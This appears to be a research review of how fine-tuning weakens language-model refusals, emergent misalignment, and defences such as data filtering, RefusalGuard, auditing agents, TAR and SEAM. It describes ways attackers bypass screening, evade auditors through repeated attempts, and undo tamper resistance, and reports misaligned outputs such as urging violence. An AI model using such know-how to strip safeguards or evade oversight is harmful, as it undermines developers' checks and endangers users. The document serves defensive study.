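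They tested it on three small models, using only harmless requests and harmless answers. An automatic content filter flagged none of the examples. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness on one set of harmful requests, scored from 1 to 5, was 2.82, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The effect grew with how often the model had initially refused the training requests. Across four matched datasets, the share it initially refused rose from 6% to 88%, and the harmfulness score rose from 1.07 to 2.03.

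To catch such examples, a developer that screens training data would have to compare each one with what the original model would have said.

But the offset account does not obviously explain why ordinary Alpaca data did so much harm in the other two studies, and the reason is still unclear. Wang and colleagues found that the original Llama refuses only about 3% of ordinary Alpaca requests, so the training has very little caution to override. Consistent with this, the data did almost no harm in their experiments.

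All three groups think a model can lose its refusals without learning anything harmful, but none has shown how this happens. Cao and colleagues found correlations across many models, Guo and colleagues intervened on two models, and Wang and colleagues say they have not established a mechanism and cannot predict which datasets will cause trouble. None of the groups tested a model with more than 32 billion weights, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the largest commercial systems.

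If a fine-tuned model's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a company that hosts fine-tuning can easily restore the model's refusals or use a probe to flag harmful requests. Neither measure helps against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

### How far to trust a safety score

The three studies all trained Llama-3.1-8B on versions of Alpaca, and their results range from almost no damage to severe damage:

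| Study | Training | Result on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | LoRA, 1,600 examples | 34–59% answered |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA, 100 examples | 2% unsafe |
| Guo and colleagues | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 45% unsafe |
| Guo and colleagues | Full, 100 examples | 75% unsafe |
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary data, 1,000 examples | Average harmfulness 1.13 out of 5 |

The groups used different training settings, test requests and scoring rules, any of which could account for much of the spread in results. A statement such as "benign fine-tuning raises harmful compliance by 20 points" therefore means little without those details.

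Even a single group repeating its own experiment can get different results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open-weight models, saved 150 versions along the way, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Training on Alpaca or Dolly made both models substantially less safe every time, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama with 1 billion weights complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed.

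Some of the variation comes from randomness in how models write. Most chat services have a model choose its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Fraser and colleagues asked one fine-tuned version of Llama several times for abuse aimed at Asian students. It scolded the user on one run and produced the abuse on another. Raising the temperature made the Llama versions comply more often on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral versions.

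Compliance is also an imperfect measure of harm. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, a Llama version replied with a bland remark about the economy, while a Mistral version gave a list of insults. The automatic judge counted both replies as compliance.

These problems matter for any rule that requires developers to test a model after fine-tuning. If the rule sets a pass mark and requires only one test, a model near the mark will pass or fail by luck. The clinic might have to fix a model that was fine, or might deploy one that wasn't. An adversary could retrain with new seeds until a version passed. Testing several times, and failing models that come close to the mark, would help with both problems but costs more.

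Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions instead of the datasets' answers, and its safety declined only slightly. The damage therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar content or style of the new answers, not from the training process itself. Notes written by a clinic's doctors would be unfamiliar to the model in the same way.

Fraser and colleagues got a different result from GPT-4o-mini, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. The model complied with harmful requests less often after training. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. This is good for customers but makes it hard for outsiders to learn what fine-tuning did to the model.

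### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals gives harmful answers to people who ask for them. A clinic's model, for example, might explain how to make explosives to someone who asks. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow, flawed data starts giving harmful answers to people who didn't ask for them, so the clinic's model might give a patient dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question.

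Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Secure code did not have this effect. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither did insecure code when the training data presented it as teaching material, so the effect depends on the context of the code as well as its flaws.

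Researchers have since produced the effect in many other ways. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) lists experiments that used bad advice, models with only half a billion weights, or reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers took examples of gaming a scoring system, filtered out anything harmful, trained GPT-4.1 on the rest, and still got misaligned answers.

Even training on harmless data can produce misaligned answers at a low rate. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a model on unpopular tastes in art and music and found that 5.9% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They compare this with 4.0% in another group's study of insecure code. Rates this small are hard to compare across studies, but they suggest that some of what researchers call misalignment may be a general side effect of unusual training data.

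The effect is also less general than early reports implied. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, fine-tuning on insecure code produces it only in the versions specialised for programming.

Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, fine-tuning eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

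Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model behaves badly every time. The average was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and almost exactly zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Size did not predict the result. The two newest models were the least affected, but it would be premature to conclude that developers have solved the problem. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA simply reached less of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design. They also ran each combination only once, and Cao's and Fraser's results show how much a seed can matter. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect a model that had become less competent.

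Researchers disagree about the cause. One popular explanation is that the training activates something like an evil persona, which then answers every question. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the effect is more ordinary. They found that misbehaviour declined as questions became less similar to the training data, as represented by the original model (the rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73). Rewriting training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If a persona had taken over the whole model, the format should not matter so much.

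In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and reproduced the effect, then seemed to reverse it with only 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid reversal disappeared. A developer trying to repair a misaligned model with a few good examples could easily make the same mistake.

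Rao and colleagues also gave their model a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, which supports treating this as a separate failure from lost refusals. However, the two failures are not completely separate. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, average refusal rates moved by only a few points in either direction, yet some models produced more dangerous content when asked. The increase was smallest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

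A developer that checks only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment. So could one that uses the usual short test, the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues that most studies ask. Models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code scored zero for misalignment on those questions, but their discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the possible increase.

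## Can a company offer fine-tuning and keep its safeguards?

A company that hosts fine-tuning sees the customer's data, runs the training and keeps the finished model on its own servers, so it can step in at several points if the clinic's note-taking model starts to lose its refusals. The clinic would welcome that, but a customer who wants the refusals gone will try to get around each check. Most existing defences work better against accidental loss of refusals than against deliberate attempts to remove them.

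### From upload to use

Fine-tuning is simple for the customer. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the clinic would put example requests and ideal answers into a file, upload it, choose a base model and start a job that takes minutes or hours. The file must contain at least ten examples. This minimum doesn't prevent misuse, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

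The company can vet the customer before accepting the file. OpenAI now accepts fine-tuning jobs only from organisations that already use fine-tuned models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, offers one kind of GPT-5 fine-tuning only to some customers, an arrangement it calls "gated". Vetting doesn't prevent accidents, because a customer like the clinic should pass it. It mainly helps by making it harder for a banned adversary to return under another name.

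The company can then screen the data. Microsoft checks the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible. This catches crude attempts, but the clinic's records would pass and might still weaken the model's refusals.

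So both companies also test the finished model before the customer can use it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content. OpenAI tests for 13 categories, including propaganda, sexual content involving minors, and "illicit" advice, such as how to shoplift. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. The clinic can use that information to repair its model, but an adversary can also use it to see what to work on.

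The choice of categories matters for the more serious risks. OpenAI's "illicit" category is broad enough to cover instructions for hacking or making weapons. None of Microsoft's four categories clearly covers hacking, and they would cover weapons only as a form of violence. Neither company's guide gives its pass marks or error rates, so outsiders can't judge how reliable a pass is.

The tests can also fail harmless models. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it, and the model failed OpenAI's check. The customer then retrained with the same seed and settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and that model failed too. Somebody replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem. The cause was probably a change on OpenAI's side. Fraser and colleagues'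 results had shown that a borderline model can pass or fail by luck, but here the seed was the same.

The company can keep monitoring the model once it is in use. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters that block requests and answers above a severity threshold. Customers can configure these filters, but they can't change the thresholds in Microsoft's fine-tuning tests.

Google has also offered hosted fine-tuning, as has Anthropic through Amazon. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers at FAR.AI bypassed the screening of training data at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google's service did not block harmful training data. Fine-tuned models from all three companies then complied with most harmful requests. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks, but they knew of no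 defence that was sure to stop a more sophisticated attacker.

Other services fine-tune open-weight models for their customers. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lets customers turn models from the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families into custom models they own. Customers write the code that controls the training, and Together AI supplies the computing power. Thinking Machines sells a similar service called Tinker. These companies could screen data and vet customers as OpenAI does, but this would prevent less misuse because anyone they turn away can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

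### Removing the examples that do the damage

Ordinary screening checks for harmful content, and the clinic's notes contain none. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead screens for examples that make a model more compliant, whatever their subject.

They start with 100 harmful requests, each paired with one answer that complies and one that refuses. They run both kinds of answer through the model and record its average activations at each layer. The difference gives a direction:

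v = average activations for compliant answers − average activations for refusals

They then choose the single layer at which the two kinds of answer form the tightest and most separate groups. For Llama-3.1-8B this is layer 14. At that layer, they score every example in the customer's data:

score = (h_data − h_model) · v

Here h_data is the model's average activation for the answer in the training data, and h_model is its activation for the answer it would have given on its own. The dot product measures how far their difference points from refusing towards complying. Generating the model's own answer to every example would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues estimate h_model from the last token of the request.

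The score picks out examples that affect how often a model answers harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% of the harmful requests in one test set. After training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, it answered 26%. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised this to 47%, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones brought it below 1%. Wang and colleagues' work on unlearned caution seemed to need a similar comparison.

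Few customers can do without most of their data, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the riskiest fifth and trained on the rest with LoRA. The table shows harmful compliance on the same test set.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After training on everything | After removing the riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 13% | 24% | 14% |
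| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 13% | 79% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11% | 62% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11% | 81% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 10% | 62% | 27% |

The table leaves out Qwen2.5-7B trained on Dolly because some of its published results are identical to those for Llama-3-8B and look like a copying error.

The filter helped every time, but only the first model in the table remained nearly as safe as it was before fine-tuning. The two Dolly models still answered about half or more of the harmful requests. A company that relied on filtering alone would release models that should fail any sensible safety test after fine-tuning.

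Zhang and colleagues' result also conflicts with that of Guo and colleagues, who found that choosing the safest-looking Alpaca examples did not protect a Llama model. Guo and colleagues ranked examples by their effect on the weights and changed every weight in the model. Zhang and colleagues ranked them by activations, which they consider less noisy, and used LoRA. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and a company would want to know which one does before relying on the method.

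Filtering can also remove training data that customers need. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to weaken refusals, and many customers pay for fine-tuning to improve such answers.

### Training around the refusals

A company can limit what fine-tuning changes in the model without altering the training data. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) does this by protecting the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing.

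Their method freezes all of the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its activations at chosen layers as it runs. Before training, they look for a few directions in the activations of the original model that are associated with refusal. Any edit can then be split into a part that lies along those directions and a part that doesn't. Training minimises

loss = task loss + λ · average ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

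where h is the original activation, h′ is the edited one, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The constant λ sets how heavily to penalise that part. The rest of the edit carries no penalty, which leaves the model room to learn the clinic's format.

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three harmless datasets: school maths, medical exam questions and general instructions. After ordinary LoRA training, the models answered between 33% and 40% of harmful requests, depending on the data and the test set. With RefusalGuard, they answered between 3% and 6%, and their accuracy on the task was about two percentage points lower than with LoRA.

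LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in more than the penalty, so a better test is to change only λ. With λ at zero, harmful compliance rose from 7% to 41% over the training run. With λ at 0.1 it ended at 12%, and with λ at 0.5 it stayed at 7%. The score for useful tasks fell from 0.781 without the penalty to 0.772 with λ at 0.1 and 0.749 with λ at 0.5. The penalty therefore seems to provide most of the protection, and a company could choose how much usefulness to give up for it by adjusting λ.

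However, some of the results are hard to reconcile with other evidence. In Asif and Amiri's experiments, training a Llama model with LoRA on maths and medical datasets severely damaged its safeguards. Cao and colleagues trained the same model with LoRA on the same datasets and found that it still answered no more than 1% of harmful requests. RefusalGuard may look so effective partly because Asif and Amiri's training settings or test requests made the unprotected models look so unsafe.

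The results for RefusalGuard also conflict across measures of harm. After maths training with RefusalGuard, the Llama model refused 96.5% of the requests in one test set, yet 24% of its answers were given the highest or nearly the highest rating for harmfulness. It is hard to see how refusals could earn such ratings. With LoRA, 42% of answers were rated that harmful, so RefusalGuard still did better, but by a much smaller margin than the refusal rates suggest.

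Asif and Amiri also tried training on ten harmful examples. LoRA models based on Llama then answered 69% to 75% of harmful requests, while RefusalGuard models answered at most 2%. RefusalGuard hurt performance more this time, with maths accuracy of 67% compared with 76% for LoRA. Ten examples is a fairly small attack, and an attacker who knew about the penalty might do better.

A company can impose a penalty like this only if it controls the training code, as it does in a service like OpenAI's, where customers supply a file and choose a few settings. Customers who write their own training code, as they do on Together AI's service, could leave the penalty out, and so could anyone training a downloaded model.

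### Building safety into pretraining

The developer can also try to make a model's refusals more durable before customers fine-tune it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a small language model (1.7 billion weights) to test whether safety lasts longer if the model learns it from the start of training.

The researchers rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had another AI model rewrite the moderately harmful text to explain the dangers or give historical context. For instance, a postcard of a lynching became the subject of a conversation between a child and a parent about racism. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and then into articles about the ethics of the same subject.

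They also inserted a special warning tag throughout unsafe passages, so the model learned to predict the tag near harmful material. While the model writes an answer, a search procedure uses these predictions to steer it, looking one step ahead and discarding the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to the tag.

After pretraining, Maini and colleagues gave every version of the model the same kind of ordinary safety training, and all of them then refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned them on school maths problems.

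| Pretraining | Harmful compliance after fine-tuning on maths |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

Leaving out the harmful text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits Casper and colleagues' judgement that filtering does little for general habits such as refusing. The timing of the tags also mattered. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only after pretraining, the model complied with around 30% of harmful requests after the maths training.

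If this works for large models, it would be the least intrusive defence for the clinic, which could train on all its data however it liked. But the model was tiny by commercial standards, and the published comparison uses one harmless dataset. The method also can't protect existing models, because the developer has to pretrain from scratch. And it is a defence against accidents, so safety that survives training on some maths problems may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it, especially by someone who holds the weights.

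### Auditing the whole job

A check of only the training data or only the finished model misses many attacks by a determined adversary, because the training examples may all look harmless and the model may behave well on a standard test. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent access to both the data and the model and asked it to investigate.

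The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, without any special training. The researchers chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. The agent could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, and compare the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same question. It could also write short programs and run a test of 330 harmful requests, adapting them to anything suspicious it had found in the data. After about 20 steps, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

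Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were made using known attacks, and OpenAI's existing checks had caught none of them. The other five were trained on harmless data. The agent audited each model 20 times. The table shows how often it detected the attacks at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless models.

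| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Everything, including the adapted test | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent did much better when it could use clues from the fine-tuning data to question the model. It caught every kind of attack at least once, though some far more often than others. This is an advantage of hosting, because a company that sees only the finished model doesn't have those clues.

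However, the headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile. Only 100 audits were of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues raised the threshold enough to remove it, detection fell to 6.2%. A different setup looked more reliable. Ten agents, each able only to read data and question the models, ran separate audits, and an eleventh reviewed their reports. Together they detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms.

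Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on a harmless dataset to use Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Another harmless dataset, Alpaca, weakens refusals in many models. Egler and colleagues counted high scores for these models as mistakes because nobody had meant any harm. That makes sense for a company that wants to catch criminals, but one that wants to avoid releasing unsafe models would want the warning, and so would the clinic.

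Honest customers vastly outnumber attackers, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models in the eight months since it launched its fine-tuning service. Suppose, as a guess, that one job in a thousand is malicious. Out of 100,000 jobs, an agent with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so about one flag in 19 would be right. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a closer look or a request to repair the model, but not if it leads to a ban.

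An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, someone who made three attempts would get at least one past the agent 82% of the time. Vetting customers could help most here, because repeated attempts are much harder if the first detection closes the account and the attacker can't easily open another. Egler and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt to the agent. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they warn that a skilled adversary might succeed.

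### What closing the service prevents

A company can avoid all of these difficulties by not offering fine-tuning. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three steps, according to its page of retired products. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it did the same for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

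Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last training jobs.

OpenAI told developers it was withdrawing the service because they no longer need it. In an email quoted by Tessl, which sells AI coding tools, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether OpenAI was trying to save money. Neither explanation is about safety, but the withdrawal will still affect it.

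Closing OpenAI's fine-tuning platform probably has little effect on a determined adversary. A developer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, said the models still available for training were versions of GPT-4.1 and, for reinforcement learning, o4-mini. These models date from April 2025, and people can now download more capable open-weight models. An adversary who loses access to GPT-4.1 can train one of those instead, with nobody screening the data or testing the result.

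Even OpenAI's own models can still be fine-tuned elsewhere. Microsoft has announced that existing customers can keep fine-tuning GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026, and GPT-4.1 until it retires the base model (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

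Withholding fine-tuning achieves more when the model is better than anything people can download. If a company never lets customers train its newest model, an adversary has to wait until an open-weight model catches up, and that delay is the restriction's main benefit. According to the developers, OpenAI's self-serve customers could not train its newest models anyway, so closing the service adds little to that protection.

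The effect on careless users could even be harmful. If the clinic still wants a customised model, it might follow OpenAI's advice and give a newer model better instructions, which would leave the refusals untouched. But it might instead fine-tune an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI's service tested each finished model before anyone could use it, whereas the clinic would get no such test unless it knew to run one.

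## Can downloadable models be made to resist fine-tuning?

An adversary OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model and train it on a rented computer, where no developer's checks apply. Licence terms still apply but are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

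Tamper resistance builds protection into a model's weights to make misuse harder, though not impossible. Adding difficulty is useful only up to a point. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no attacker will use a large fraction of the computing power it took to pretrain the model, because someone with that much could train a new model without safeguards. The practical limit is much lower, since an attacker can also switch to a model that someone else has already altered.

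### Measuring resistance

Researchers measure tamper resistance by attacking a defended model and recording how much training it takes before the model answers harmful requests again. Many count training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights once. Others count examples, computing time or money. These units are hard to compare. For example, an attack of 500 steps uses 2,000 examples if each batch holds four, but 32,000 if each holds 64.

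*HARC* (2026) proposes a defence that failed after fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, roughly as fast as ordinary safety training, while an older defence called circuit breakers lasted for about 400. The paper attributes the difference to how much of the model's internal activity each defence changes. HARC changes little, which helps it avoid refusing harmless requests but also makes it easier to undo. Another defence seemed to last longer, but it refused so many harmless requests that few people would want to use the model.

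A good measurement also has to check that the attacked model still works, because some attacks produce models that look dangerous because they no longer refuse, but are too incompetent to help anyone. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model becomes more harmful while its score on a test of general knowledge falls by no more than 10%.

The hardest part is choosing which attacks to prepare for, because a developer has to do this before release, whereas an adversary can study the finished model and try something else. Casper and colleagues say that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outsiders test them. Part of that gap may arise because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. Several hundred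 steps is still discouraging, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think it is unclear whether collecting the training data is a bigger obstacle.

*TamperBench* is an attempt to make these tests comparable, and it is the source of the University of Waterloo's announcement that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering, including ordinary fine-tuning of the sort the clinic might do. For each combination of model and attack, they tested 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. At its most harmful, every model scored above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of its general knowledge score.

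Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with extra defences, so those defences did not prevent the worst case either. Searching through 40 settings adds work for the attacker, but only a modest amount for models of this size.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data for 64 steps and measuring how much of the unwanted behaviour has returned. It uses the result to adjust the weights the model had before the attack, so that the next attack will achieve less. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers repeated this 750 times. The training minimises

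loss = λ₁ · average of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · U(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. H is high if the attack has succeeded, and U is high if the model has lost ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

The choice of training objective mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text, which eventually thwarted the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

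TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking, but not the dangerous details. Random guessing would score 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | Best rival after attack | TAR after attack |
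|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 41.3% | 28.6% |

These results were striking because attacks restored most of the lost knowledge under every rival method. But the method also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for the clinic and everyone else who uses the model for legitimate work.

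Averages can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied against kinds of fine-tuning that need fewer computing resources, and against some training settings that were not in the simulated attacks used to train it. They thought later work could easily fix this.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five attacks, the protected model gave harmful answers to an average of 63.9% of test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version of Llama. Even without an attack, TAR lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

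TAR has held up poorly in outside tests. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, report that Qi and other researchers repeated the attacks on TAR and another defence with small changes, such as a different random seed or different training software. These changes were enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues also found that the TAR model scored above 0.74 in its worst case, but they were measuring refusals, so their result bears more on TAR's weaker claim than on its main one.

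Researchers are still developing the idea. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method that also trains models against simulated attacks. According to the paper, PATCHER's training stays stable without the careful adjustment for each model size that TAR needs.

### SEAM: making the attack backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning wreck a model's general abilities, since a model retrained for harm is dangerous only if it still works.

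Training adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction improves its answers to the examples. SEAM arranges the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers also makes ordinary answers worse. It minimises

loss = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

The first term pushes the model away from giving harmful answers, so an attacker has to change it more to elicit them. The second trains it to refuse. In the third, g_harm and g_ordinary are the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples, which show how the loss on each changes with the weights. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising it pushes them towards opposite directions. The constants α and β control how much the second and third terms count.

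Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and people could still fine-tune the model for ordinary tasks about as well as before. Under the strongest attacks, the average score dropped below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. When the researchers left out the third term of the loss, attacks no longer damaged the model's general abilities, so that term seems to cause the self-destruction.

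Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main series achieved this, but one elsewhere in the paper did. When they attacked the model with kinds of harmful material that SEAM had not trained on, the weakest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. In another test, the model's harmfulness score ended at 9.5%, just below the threshold, with its general abilities intact. Both results are far better than the unprotected model's scores of 27.1% and 76.6%, but they suggest that SEAM works best against strong attacks.

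The tests used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues say that SEAM's effect on very large models is unknown. They tried a few attacks adapted to the defence but left others for future work, including the ones that would most interest a determined adversary, which are designed to preserve the model's abilities.

SEAM's results for careless users are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned protected and unprotected models on requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. Before fine-tuning, both had refused every unsafe request in a separate test. Afterwards, the protected model refused 98% of unsafe requests, compared with 90% for the unprotected one, and it also refused fewer safe requests. A defence that a skilled attacker could beat might still be good enough for the clinic.

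### Longer attacks and other routes

If a defence withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning, an adversary can train for 5,000. Zloczower and colleagues tested longer training against six defences, each applied to four models and attacked at three training speeds. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the defended model became more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, the harmfulness scores of the six defended versions ended within 0.013 of the undefended version's score.

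The defences had some partial successes. One kept harmfulness low throughout in one of the models, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning but don't prevent it.

They did not test TAR or SEAM in this way, but they include both in a survey of fifteen defences and argue that all fifteen rely on limited assumptions about the attacker. TAR trains the model against a short simulated attack. SEAM links harmful training to a loss of ability, but nothing maintains that link once an attacker starts changing the weights. This is a good reason to expect both defences to weaken under longer training, but it is still a prediction.

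Attackers can also defeat both TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning the model, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026).

If a model retains harmful knowledge, someone may therefore be able to extract it in a way the developer did not anticipate, however well the model resists retraining. A developer who has tested a model only against fine-tuning can say that the model is hard to fine-tune, but not that it is safe to release. Measures that keep the knowledge out of the model, such as filtering biological text from the pretraining data, depend less on predicting how an adversary will try to extract it.

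### Curious users, criminals and states

How much a costly safeguard matters depends on who has to pay. An adversary will choose the cheapest of at least three options:

cost to the adversary = min(removing the safeguard, finding an altered copy, using another model)

Making the first option more expensive achieves nothing if either of the others is already cheaper. The table compares three kinds of adversary, with rough guesses for their budgets.

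| | Curious user | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can follow instructions | Can learn or hire what it needs | Employs specialists |
| Budget | Tens of dollars and an evening | Thousands of dollars | Millions of dollars |
| A safeguard that lasts several hundred steps | May be enough to put them off | A small expense | No real obstacle |
| Likely way round it | Download an altered copy | Download a copy, or alter a model once and sell access | Alter a model or train its own |

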